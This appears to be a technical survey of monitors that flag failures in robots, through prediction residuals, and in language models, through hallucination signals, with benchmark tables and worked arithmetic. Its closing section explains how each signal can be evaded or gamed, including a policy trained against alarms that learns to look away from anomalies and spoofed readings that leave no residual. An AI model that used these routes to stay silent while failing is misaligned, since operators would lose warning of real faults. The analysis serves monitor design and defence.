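Disagreement among such networks is a different signal, because it depends only on their predictions, not on the result. When the robot first reaches the wax, every network receives a familiar state and command, so they all wrongly predict about 1 m and their disagreement is low.

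*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) defines a transition as OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. In practice, the method flags transitions that would have been improbable in training. This covers both states that the agent rarely visited and familiar states in which the surroundings now respond differently, such as the waxed floor.

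Their detector uses five autoencoders that reconstruct the next state with the current state as context. The table compares its AUROC with that of uncertainty about future reward, estimated with dropout, following Sedlmeier and colleagues.

| Simulated task | Transitions, rare states | Transitions, changed physics | Value uncertainty, rare states | Value uncertainty, changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
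| Moon lander | 0.852 | 0.714 | 0.850 | 0.583 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.936 | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.376 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.823 | 0.614 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.771 | 0.737 | 0.755 | 0.669 |

Value uncertainty was competitive at detecting rare states but worse at detecting changed physics in all four tasks. An agent's uncertainty about its future reward can be low in a familiar state because its estimate does not account for a change in gravity or friction.

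The guarantee in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds. Prashant and colleagues set the threshold using only transitions from the training environment, so the guaranteed detection rate depends on the assumption that anomalous transitions have errors at least as large as normal ones. The method also produces many false alarms. For a guaranteed rate of 95%, the threshold is one that 95% of normal errors exceed. An alarm requires the errors of all five autoencoders to exceed it, but this would still happen on 77% of normal steps if the errors were independent.

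For robots with cameras, the predicted state is usually a compressed description of the next image. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) computes two scores from one such world model: its uncertainty about the next state and its actual prediction error. Both outperformed five other detectors. In a simulated block-pushing task, the uncertainty score rose when the researchers reduced the block's friction. This was possible because the model's input includes recent states and actions, which soon included the strange results of earlier pushes. The score also rose when the researchers recoloured the block, so a transition signal based on images may raise a false alarm over the repainted walls of case A.

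Huang and colleagues, who developed the surgical monitor, object that a model's uncertainty measures its confidence in a forecast, not whether the forecast came true. Their world model receives features from four past images and the next four commanded actions. A flow network then converts the features observed after those actions into noise values, which are unusually large if the result does not fit the actions. The test failures included a frozen camera and an instrument that moved by a different amount than commanded. The monitor took an average of 0.98 seconds to detect the failures it caught from the wrist camera.

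### Nine faults on a moon lander

OOD-RL-Bench lets researchers compare PEDM with signals that do not use the action. Mittag and colleagues ran 20 flights of 500 steps for each fault and introduced the fault at step 166, leaving 334 steps to detect it. For five of the nine faults, the table shows which detector had the highest AUROC and which raised an alarm soonest. The time-series detector summarises recent readings using statistics such as their average, slope and range.

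| Fault | Best AUROC | Its delay in steps | Fastest detector | Its delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to readings | Time series, 0.999 | 0.1 | Time series, 0.999 | 0.1 |
| All movements enlarged | PEDM, 0.927 | 297 | Time series, 0.899 | 27 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | PEDM, 0.869 | 326 | Time series, 0.799 | 81 |
| Readings delayed | PEDM, 0.697 | 323 | Time series, 0.533 | 73 |
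| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM, 0.636 | 334 | CUSUM, 0.470 | 146 |

PEDM had the best average AUROC over all nine faults, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal flights, so one unusual moment in a normal flight could set a level that faulty flights rarely reached. A flight without an alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps. PEDM averaged 334 steps on the main-engine fault, so it gave no useful warning in any of the 20 flights.

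A lower threshold would have raised alarms earlier but also caused more false alarms. To flag 95% of the steps with enlarged movements, PEDM would also have flagged 17% of normal steps. To flag the same share of steps with the main-engine fault, it would have flagged 88% of normal steps. On the last two faults, the fastest detectors had AUROCs close to chance, so their early alarms were probably accidental.

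The low AUROC for the main-engine fault may be partly due to how the benchmark labels steps. It counts every step after the onset as faulty, including steps on which the main engine is off and the lander moves normally. If the engine fired on 27% of steps, a detector that recognised every affected step would score only about 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.64.

### A score that rises in every flight

One of the eight detectors, Lyapunov divergence, measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. It had an AUROC of 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared its scores after a fault began with its scores from earlier in the same flight. But its score also tends to rise during flights without any fault. When the researchers labelled the later part of normal flights "faulty", the detector separated it from the earlier part with an AUROC of 0.812.

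Even a score that only counts the steps since take-off would reach a perfect 1.0 on this test, because every later step has a higher count than every earlier one. The benchmark's matched comparison removes this effect by comparing each step of a faulty flight with the same step of a fault-free one. With this change, Lyapunov divergence fell to 0.539, close to guessing, and PEDM fell from 0.935 to 0.874. The AUROCs in the table of faults also use the matched comparison.

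A real monitor has no fault-free run of the same flight to compare against, but it can learn what score is normal at each stage of a task and measure deviations from that.

### Faults that unfold over many steps

A prediction for a single step can miss a fault that is only visible over time. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of dust on a robot's camera lens, which causes similar errors in one image after another. They imitated this with noise in which each value depends on the previous one:

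Yₜ = φ Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The values are independent when φ is 0, and each stays close to the last when φ is 0.95. The researchers trained detectors with independent noise and then introduced correlated noise of the same overall size. In their simplest test, where the observation was only noise, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51. The last value of independent noise doesn't help predict the next, so a model trained on it learns to always predict the average. Its errors are then as large as the noise, whether or not the noise is correlated.

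Their own detector, DEXTER (detection via extraction of time series representations), had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.89 on the same test. It computes hundreds of statistics from a window of the last ten observations, including how strongly successive values correlate, and passes them to isolation forests. These repeatedly split the training data at random values, and an unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits. DEXTER is strictly an input-side signal, since it uses neither the policy nor its actions, but a series of observations also records the effects of those actions.

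PEDM was much better than DEXTER at detecting sudden, severe changes. When a strong outside force pushed a simulated cart with a pole, PEDM had an AUROC of 1.00 and DEXTER 0.56. With CUSUM added to both, PEDM raised an alarm after about one step, while DEXTER raised none within the time limit. DEXTER was better at detecting a minor change in the mass of the cart's parts, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.60 for PEDM. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both.

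### How much does the action add?

The researchers behind OOD-RL-Bench later published a larger comparison of 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, also introduced a detector called ACTI. It has one network that predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and another that works backwards from the next state to the current one:

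iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

The idea was that some steps, such as a bumpy landing, are hard to predict in both directions. If the two log-likelihoods are −2 and −1 in free flight and −9 and −8 during landing, the difference is −1 both times, so the landing raises no alarm. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations this difference is from its normal average at that step, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

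The table gives results averaged over all six tasks, using the matched comparison and the four faults that the researchers could test in every task.

| Detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 |
| ACTI without the action | 0.949 | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46.4 |
| CUSUM on observations | 0.740 | 182.5 |

Access to the action raised the AUROC by only 0.010 and triggered the alarm about six steps earlier. An earlier pilot with a single policy had suggested a gain of 0.09, but it compared different stages of the same episode, so it did not control for the timing effect.

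Mittag and colleagues attribute the small gain to the policies, which nearly always chose the same action in the same state, apart from a little random exploration. A model could therefore infer the action from the state. For example, if the warehouse robot always drives forward in an open aisle, a model can learn to predict 1 m of progress without being given the command. The command matters at the pillar in case D, where the robot may go either way. If the robot steers left but slides right, a model without the command won't flag the mismatch, because going right is also a normal outcome there.

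The choice of faults may also have kept the gain small, since three of the four altered only the recorded observations. The fourth was a stuck actuator, which carries out an old command instead of the new one. But including the action made almost no difference even when a fault affected only certain actions. On such a fault in a small version of the video game Breakout, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.894 with the action and 0.897 without it. PEDM, which also uses the action, reached only 0.600.

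The backward network did not help. A version with only the forward network had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, and the researchers recommend it. Most of the identifiable improvement came from simple processing of the scores. In tests at medium fault severity, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, and comparing each score with what is normal at that step added another 0.009. Control engineers have long accumulated residuals for the same reason. CUSUM did poorly in this comparison because it accumulated deviations in the observations themselves, which change during any normal episode.

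The delays in the table look short partly because the thresholds let nearly all the detectors raise an alarm on about 5% of normal steps. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of about 20 steps, not much longer than the 17.5 for ACTI without the action. A 5% rate also means false alarms on about 25 steps of a normal 500-step episode, too many for an operator to tolerate if each one stopped the robot.

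### The need for an accurate model

A large prediction error may mean that the world has changed or that the model is poor, and the two are hardest to tell apart when the change is small. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 when the fault made the lander's movements 2.2 times as large, 0.826 at 1.6 times and only 0.608 at 1.15 times. A monitor might therefore miss that a robot is on a slightly slippery floor unless it accumulates evidence over time.

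A poorly trained world model can be worse than none. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) describes a method that uses a learned world model to sort unfamiliar actions while training an agent on recorded data. The agents consistently did worse when the researchers stopped training the model after 10,000 or 20,000 steps instead of 100,000, and on one dataset they could do worse than a version without a model. These experiments measured the agents' performance, not alarms, but a monitor also depends on accurate predictions.

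In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) argue that a model is often unnecessary. For each sensor, their detector uses only the average reading over a short window and the similarity of the latest reading to the earlier ones in that window. They report that it matched or beat existing detectors with about 600 times less computation. This works if the fault makes the readings abnormal. But if the warehouse robot sometimes drives slowly, progress of 0.6 m per step is a normal reading, and only a comparison with the command reveals the slip.

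Predicting images also takes time. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for long robot tasks, uses a large pretrained world model, and its developers list computing demands and latency as a key limitation for robots that must react quickly. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the monitor's task as deciding when to stop trusting the current action chunk. An alarm raised after the chunk ends is too late for that decision.

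Even with a perfect model, a transition signal would not detect the problem in case B, because it measures whether actions have their expected results. The robot drives past the moved parcel, but each command to move 1 m produces 1 m of movement, so the residual stays at zero.

In case C the signal responds to the right problem, but only after the robot has acted. This delay is acceptable if small mismatches come before the dangerous one. If the whole aisle is waxed, the robot slips while driving, and the alarm at the fourth step can stop it well before it has to brake in front of the rack. If only the last metre is waxed, the first large residual may not appear until the robot collides with the rack.

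## Language models facing questions they cannot answer

When a robot's wheels slip, its next sensor reading shows that it has moved less than expected. A language model that gives a false birthplace usually gets no such correction, because users rarely ask questions they can already answer. A monitor therefore has to detect hallucinations from the prompt, the model's activations and the answer. Hallucinations are fluent statements that are false or that the supplied material does not support.

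### Odd wording and missing knowledge

Any current model can answer the badly written prompt "capital france wot is it called pls". As with the repainted walls of case A, the input is strange but the system copes. The question "Where was Alice Brown, a schoolteacher in Leeds in the 1950s, born?" is in plain English, but it probably asks for a fact the model never learned. It resembles the waxed floor of case C, where the input looks ordinary and the system fails.

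Input-side scores can easily rank these two prompts the wrong way round. One such score is prompt perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the prompt's tokens, which are words or word fragments. If every token of the misspelled prompt has a probability of 1/50, its perplexity is 50. Suppose the question about the teacher has 12 tokens, of which 11 have a probability of 1/10 and one, in the name, has a probability of 1/1,000. Its perplexity is only about 15, because the score averages over all the tokens. A monitor could use the probability of the least likely token instead, but it would also flag questions about famous people with rare names.

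Perplexity is an input-side signal only if a model other than the monitored one computes the probabilities. The same is true of embedding distance, which measures how far a prompt's embedding is from those of reference prompts, such as questions the monitored model has answered correctly. The question about Alice Brown would probably be close to "Where was Alan Turing, a mathematician in Manchester in the 1950s, born?" An embedding captures the topic and form of a question, but not whether a particular model has learned the answer. Both scores are more useful for catching corrupted text, an unsupported language or a subject a service was never meant to cover.

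### Selective generation

Distance from the training data had a clearer meaning when each language model did one job. Ren and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), studied models that summarise or translate text. They proposed selective generation, in which the system releases an output only if a score suggests it will be good.

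The researchers compared three sources for this score: the input embedding, the output embedding, and the perplexity of the generated text according to the model itself. The input embedding is the average of the features with which the model represents the source text, and the output embedding is the same average for the generated text. For each embedding, they used a version of the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual the features were. All three sources, including the input embedding, are output-side signals.

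Perplexity was a reasonable guide to quality on familiar kinds of text. When the inputs changed, Ren and colleagues got much better results by combining it with the embedding distance. For example, a summariser trained on news reports might write a fluent but wrong summary of a conversation. The perplexity would be low, but a large embedding distance could still signal the problem.

The embedding distance is less informative for a general chat model because the model has trained on text about almost everything. Most prompts resemble something in the training data, but the operator needs to know whether the model retained one particular fact.

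### Known names and hallucination probes

Activations can help here because a model retrieves stored facts about a name while it processes the prompt. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for traces of this in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Some features became active when the model could recall facts about the person, film, city or song named in the prompt, and others when it could not.

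These features also influenced the model's behaviour. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the chat version declined to answer questions about familiar names. When they strengthened a "known" feature, it invented facts about unfamiliar ones.

However, a model can recognise a name without knowing the requested fact. It may have processed thousands of pages about Alan Turing, none of which gave his shoe size. A monitor that relied on the "known" feature would fail to flag an invented shoe size.

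Hallucination probes are trained on answers labelled right or wrong to predict errors directly. The wrong detail can appear anywhere in an answer, and answers differ in length. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) therefore summarise nine middle layers across all the tokens of an answer. For each feature they record the peak value, the high and low ends of its range, and how much it changes from one layer to the next. They compress these summaries into 896 numbers, which a standard classifier turns into a hallucination score.

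Such probes work better in some subjects than in others. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons and tested each one on the subject it was trained on. The average AUROC was above 0.79 in five of six subjects but only 0.585 for finding security flaws in code. The researchers suspect this is because judging code requires reasoning about what a program does, whereas the other subjects depend more on recalling facts.

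### Token probability and semantic entropy

A monitor that can see the probabilities of the answer's tokens can average their negative logarithms:

−(1/n) Σ ln p(yᵢ | prompt, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Averaging the negative log-probability over all tokens can obscure a guess in a long answer. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, of which 19 have a probability of 0.99 and one, the name of a city, has a probability of 0.3. The average is 0.07, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.93. The lowest token probability is a better warning in this case. But a token can also have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase the same fact. For example, the probability may be split between "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds", which mean the same thing.

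Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures uncertainty about the meaning instead. The monitor samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, according to a separate model trained to judge such implications. Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *KA2L*, compute the entropy from the number of answers |cₖ| in each group and the total number N:

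SE = −Σ (|cₖ| / N) ln(|cₖ| / N)

Suppose that seven of ten answers place the teacher's birth in Leeds, two in York and one in Hull. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. If all ten answers were worded differently, an entropy based on exact wording would treat each as a different answer and reach the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

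If all ten sampled answers give Leeds as a woman's birthplace but she was born in Bradford, the semantic entropy is −1 ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers. No threshold can catch this error without also flagging every question the model answers correctly and consistently. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, note that hallucinations can occur at low uncertainty when a model's knowledge is systematically wrong or out of date. Even if the model gives the same wrong answer only 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it in about 60% of cases.

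High semantic entropy can also be harmless. If a user asks for any city in Yorkshire, several answers are correct. This is the same kind of aleatoric uncertainty that the robot has at the pillar in case D.

Wang and colleagues instead look for disagreement inside the model. They sample ten answers, take the activation vector at the last token of each from a middle layer, and estimate how many distinct directions the ten vectors point in. Two identical vectors count as one direction, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length count as two. This measure is finer than sorting answers into groups but has the same weakness, because ten identical wrong answers produce identical vectors and the lowest possible score.

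### Asking the model how sure it is

A monitor can also ask the model how confident it is. In the simplest version, the model states a percentage along with its answer. In a method called P(True), the monitor shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues, who studied P(True) in 2022, also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before answering.

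Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy at every level, so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibrated confidence may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures. A model that states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. A model that states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.0, although it is badly calibrated. Calibration matters to a user who reads a single percentage, while an operator who can set a threshold on past answers needs a high AUROC.

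### Head-to-head tests

*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these scores on 500 trivia questions and 500 questions about Wikipedia passages. It also tests two improvements to semantic entropy: grouping the answers more carefully, and asking each question in three paraphrases, which helps to reveal answers that depend on the wording. The table shows AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones.

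| Score | Trivia, Llama 3 8B | Trivia, Qwen3 14B | Wikipedia without the passage, Llama 3 8B | Wikipedia with the passage, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.622 | 0.595 | 0.654 | 0.602 |
| P(True) | 0.864 | 0.849 | 0.703 | 0.576 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.828 | 0.817 | 0.766 | 0.614 |
| Semantic entropy, better grouping | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.730 |
| Better grouping and paraphrases | 0.871 | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.711 |

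Token probability is clearly the weakest score when the model has to answer from memory. Semantic entropy and P(True) perform similarly, with P(True) slightly ahead on trivia. Better grouping improved the results in every column, but paraphrases made a large difference only for Qwen3 on trivia.

Most scores did worse when the model was given the passage. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of wrong answers in that setting, but rarity makes an AUROC less precise without systematically lowering it. Semantic entropy may instead work less well in this setting, because a model that misreads a passage can misread it the same way every time.

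The comparison also included the entropy of the token probabilities, which had an AUROC between 0.172 and 0.297. Reversing the score would have given 0.703 to 0.828, so it was quite informative but ranked answers in the wrong order. An operator who used it without first testing it on labelled answers would have raised alarms mostly on correct ones.

Wang and colleagues tested three older open models on four sets of questions. Their measure of distinct directions had an average AUROC of 0.765 across the 12 combinations, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy, 0.704 for a variant of P(True) and 0.637 for length-normalised token entropy. A simpler form of semantic entropy, which counts answers without using their token probabilities, reached 0.760. An operator can therefore compute almost as good a score for a model that returns only text. These figures depend on automatic labelling, which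 marked an answer as right if it shared enough wording with a reference answer, so some correct answers that were worded differently may have counted as hallucinations.

### One score per question

Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so it cannot distinguish a right answer to that question from a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues point out that the usual AUROC can hide this limitation because it compares answers across different questions.

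Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. A detector scores every answer to the easy question 0 and every answer to the hard one 1. Over all 20 answers, its AUROC is 0.90. Among answers to the same question, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. This detector is good enough to decide whether the model should answer a question, but useless for choosing the best of ten answers to it.

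Repeated questions can also inflate the results of trained probes. If some answers to a question are in the training set and others are in the test set, a probe can learn which questions are hard and score well without detecting anything about the answers. Sharma and colleagues avoid this by keeping all the answers to a question in the same set. They found that the code for at least one published detector does not do this.

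*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about very high scores. In one test, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.997 on all three models, while methods that sample several answers did no better than guessing. This pattern would arise if the test paired each question with one prewritten right answer and one prewritten wrong one. Sampling fresh answers to the question could not tell the two apart, but a probe could use differences in their style. A simple measure of attention in the first layer also reached an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. A signal this early suggests that the right and wrong answers differed in fairly superficial ways, such as length or phrasing.

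### Moving a probe to new subjects

A probe has to work on questions unlike those it was trained on, because an operator cannot label answers on every subject in advance. *TriLens* (2026) trained three kinds of probe on each of four benchmarks and tested each probe on all four.

| Probe | Average AUROC, same benchmark | Average AUROC, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
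| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |

SAPLMA, the oldest of the three, uses the activations directly. TriLens first converts each layer's activations into the token probabilities the model would give if it stopped at that layer, then computes their entropy. TriLens's AUROC stayed above 0.79 in all 12 transfers. Entropy means the same thing on every subject, whereas a pattern of raw activations may depend on the topic, which could explain part of the difference.

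*Grounding Probes* (2026) tested probes that read the activations of a separate observer model rather than those of the model that wrote the answer. The method works without access to the answering model's activations, but it is still output-side because it needs the answer. The researchers trained the probes on one labelled dataset, RAGTruth, and tested them on another, HaluEval. Across four observer models, the AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for answers to questions, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries.

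RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which probably explains the weak result on dialogue. But it does contain summaries, and the probes still lost 0.10 to 0.17 when moved to HaluEval's summaries. A probe may therefore fail to transfer between two datasets even when both involve the same kind of task.

Probes usually need someone to label the answers, but Yin and colleagues use semantic entropy to generate the labels. They sample several answers to each training question and label the question "unknown" if the entropy is high. A small network then learns to predict the label from the model's activations on the question alone. After training, detection takes one run of the model instead of many. The method has the same weakness as semantic entropy, because a question gets the label "known" if the model always gives the same wrong answer to it.

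### How training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess partly because of how researchers score them. Many benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, while declining earns nothing. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

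They propose telling the model a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected result of answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6, so declining is the better choice there.

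Rewarding only correct answers can also weaken semantic entropy as a signal. Suppose a model's probabilities for three cities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and these match the cities' true chances of being right. If the model samples answers in these proportions, it is right 34% of the time and its semantic entropy is 1.09 nats. If it always names the first city, it is right 40% of the time, so training favours this behaviour. The semantic entropy then falls to 0, although the answer is still more likely to be wrong than right. Training does not always go this far, but it can make sampled answers agree without adding any knowledge.

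Training can instead reward honest confidence. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q with its answer and subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. The best stated confidence q is always the true probability p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

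This calibrates the stated number but does not ensure that the model declines to answer when the number is low. A designer still has to set a threshold below which the system withholds the answer.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions on a wide range of subjects. The benchmark's hallucination rate is how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, as a share of the questions it does not answer correctly. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 refusals has a rate of 10 in 40, or 25%.

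The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The setting is the amount of reasoning effort.

| Model | Setting | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | October | 50% |
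| GPT-6 Astra | Max | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | November | 59% |

Among these models, greater knowledge is not associated with less guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate in the table but answered more questions correctly than every model except Claude Fable 5.2. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

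The benchmark's published overall scores fit a rule that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and scored 54, so it gave about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Opus 5.5 scored 48, which implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones. Opus 5.5 gave more of both, so which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

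The rate can also depend heavily on the version of the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon. On the updated benchmark a month later, Argon's rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed, going from 51% to 50%.

A model with a high rate may still have a usable warning signal. The rate measures only how often the model answered, and a monitor might find high semantic entropy or unusual activations for many of the wrong answers.

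### Judging a task before starting it

Many of these signals require an answer, which can take a lot of time and compute to produce. An agent that works on its own for hours should ideally predict, before it starts a task, whether it can finish it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a single question in mathematics or science, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

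The researchers had the model attempt each question five times to find out which ones it could solve. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was correct. Science questions, which were multiple-choice, needed at least three correct attempts. The researchers then compared two ways of teaching the model to predict whether a question was solvable. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce the correct decision, either alone or after a written explanation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own explanation and decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision was correct and −1 if not.

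Training a model to assess itself can change its abilities, so the researchers retested each model after training and judged its decisions against the new results. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the two decisions, followed by the share of its original problem-solving performance that the model kept.

| Model and subject | Before training | Fine-tuning, decision only | Fine-tuning, own explanation | Reinforcement learning |
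|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.51 | 0.41 / 13% | 0.65 / 95% | 0.80 / 101% |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 0.51 | 0.73 / 84% | 0.67 / 98% | 0.75 / 101% |
| OLMo2-13B, mathematics | 0.67 | 0.28 / 3% | 0.78 / 50% | 0.89 / 101% |
| Qwen3-14B, science | 0.45 | 0.20 / 7% | 0.61 / 93% | 0.57 / 100% |

Before training, the Qwen3 models were not much better at choosing between solving and delegating than a rule that always attempts the question. If a model can solve 82% of the questions, that rule gets an F1 of 0.90 for "solve" and 0 for "delegate", an average of 0.45. Fine-tuning on the decision alone often ruined the model's ability to solve problems. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability and usually gave the best decisions, though not for Qwen3-14B on science.

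A model can delegate about the right number of questions but still delegate the wrong ones. After fine-tuning on explanations from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B attempted 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions to attempt or delegate were correct. Attempting every question would have been the correct decision 81.8% of the time. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its decisions were correct.

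Yang and colleagues also compared the trained decision with signals that need no training, using Qwen3-4B on mathematics. The trained decision had an average F1 of 0.80, while untrained signals based on the question alone reached at most 0.57. Untrained signals computed from the model's answers did much better, with 0.76 for the lowest token probability in one answer, 0.75 for semantic entropy over five answers and 0.78 for simple agreement among five answers. The trained decision's advantage over these is therefore mainly that it takes less computation, since the model decides in about 151 tokens without first working out a solution.

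A separate probe on the model's activations would not change the model's abilities, but it was less accurate than reinforcement learning. In a repeat of the experiment with three random seeds, the probe scored 0.70 and 0.71 on mathematics for the two smallest Qwen3 models, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning.

The definition of "solvable" in mathematics is generous, because one correct answer in five attempts is enough. A model that gets a question right on only 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of meeting it. An operator who accepts the first answer would need a stricter definition, and the model would have to learn again which questions it can solve under that definition.

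Long tasks are harder to forecast because small errors in confidence accumulate. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and the agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, it completes the task 61% of the time. An agent that estimates its chance at 99.5% per step would predict 78%.

Barkan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict their own success, including on tasks with many steps. Every model they tested was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task, so an agent's forecast halfway through may be worse than the one it made at the start.

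## How easily each signal can be evaded, faked or trained away

The failures described so far had accidental causes, such as a waxed floor, a moved parcel or a missing fact, that were unrelated to how the monitor works. But a person who understands the monitor, or a training process that penalises the system for triggering it, can produce exactly the failures the monitor misses.

### Three sources of trouble

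An outsider who controls some of what the system observes may want to hide a danger from the monitor, or to cause false alarms that keep stopping the robot or annoy its operator into switching the monitor off. Even without an outsider, training that rewards a system for not setting off the monitor will change the system in whatever way prevents alarms, whether or not its behaviour improves.

| Signal | What hides a failure | What causes a false alarm | What training for silence can change |
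|---|---|---|---|
| Input-side score | Observations that look ordinary | Any odd-looking observation | Which observations the system meets |
| Activations | Observations that produce ordinary features | Observations that produce unusual features | The features themselves |
| Output uncertainty | Observations that make a wrong answer look certain | Observations that make a right answer look doubtful | Confidence, without any gain in skill |
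| Action consistency | Observations that lead to a steady mistake | Observations that keep changing the plan | How steady the plans are, right or wrong |
| Transition signal | Readings that match the prediction | Readings that contradict it, or a real push | How predictable the chosen actions are |

Training the policy cannot change an independent input-side monitor's score for a given image, because the monitor does not use the policy's weights. But the policy's actions determine which images the monitor receives next. A warehouse robot that loses reward for every alarm might learn to keep to familiar aisles, which may be sensible. It might also learn to point its camera away from anything unusual, and the monitor would then raise no alarm even if the robot missed a parcel as a result.

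False alarms are often easier to cause than to prevent, since even repainted walls can raise an input-side score. Operators may respond by recalibrating, but when there are few calibration rollouts, the threshold may simply be the highest score among them, and a single tampered rollout can then raise it. They should therefore know where their calibration data came from.

### False readings that leave no residual

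Control engineers have worked out precisely when false sensor data escape detection. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write y(x, u, t) for the readings at time t of a machine that starts in state x while an opponent applies the interference u. The interference is undetectable if, for some states x₁ and x₂,

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

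The readings are the same as those of an untouched machine that started somewhere else, so a monitor that uses only the readings must give the same result for both. On the waxed floor, for example, the robot moves 0.6 m per step when the policy commands 1 m. If its position sensor reports 1 m for each step, the residual (the reading minus the model's prediction) is zero. The residual is also zero for a learned world model if the false images match its predictions.

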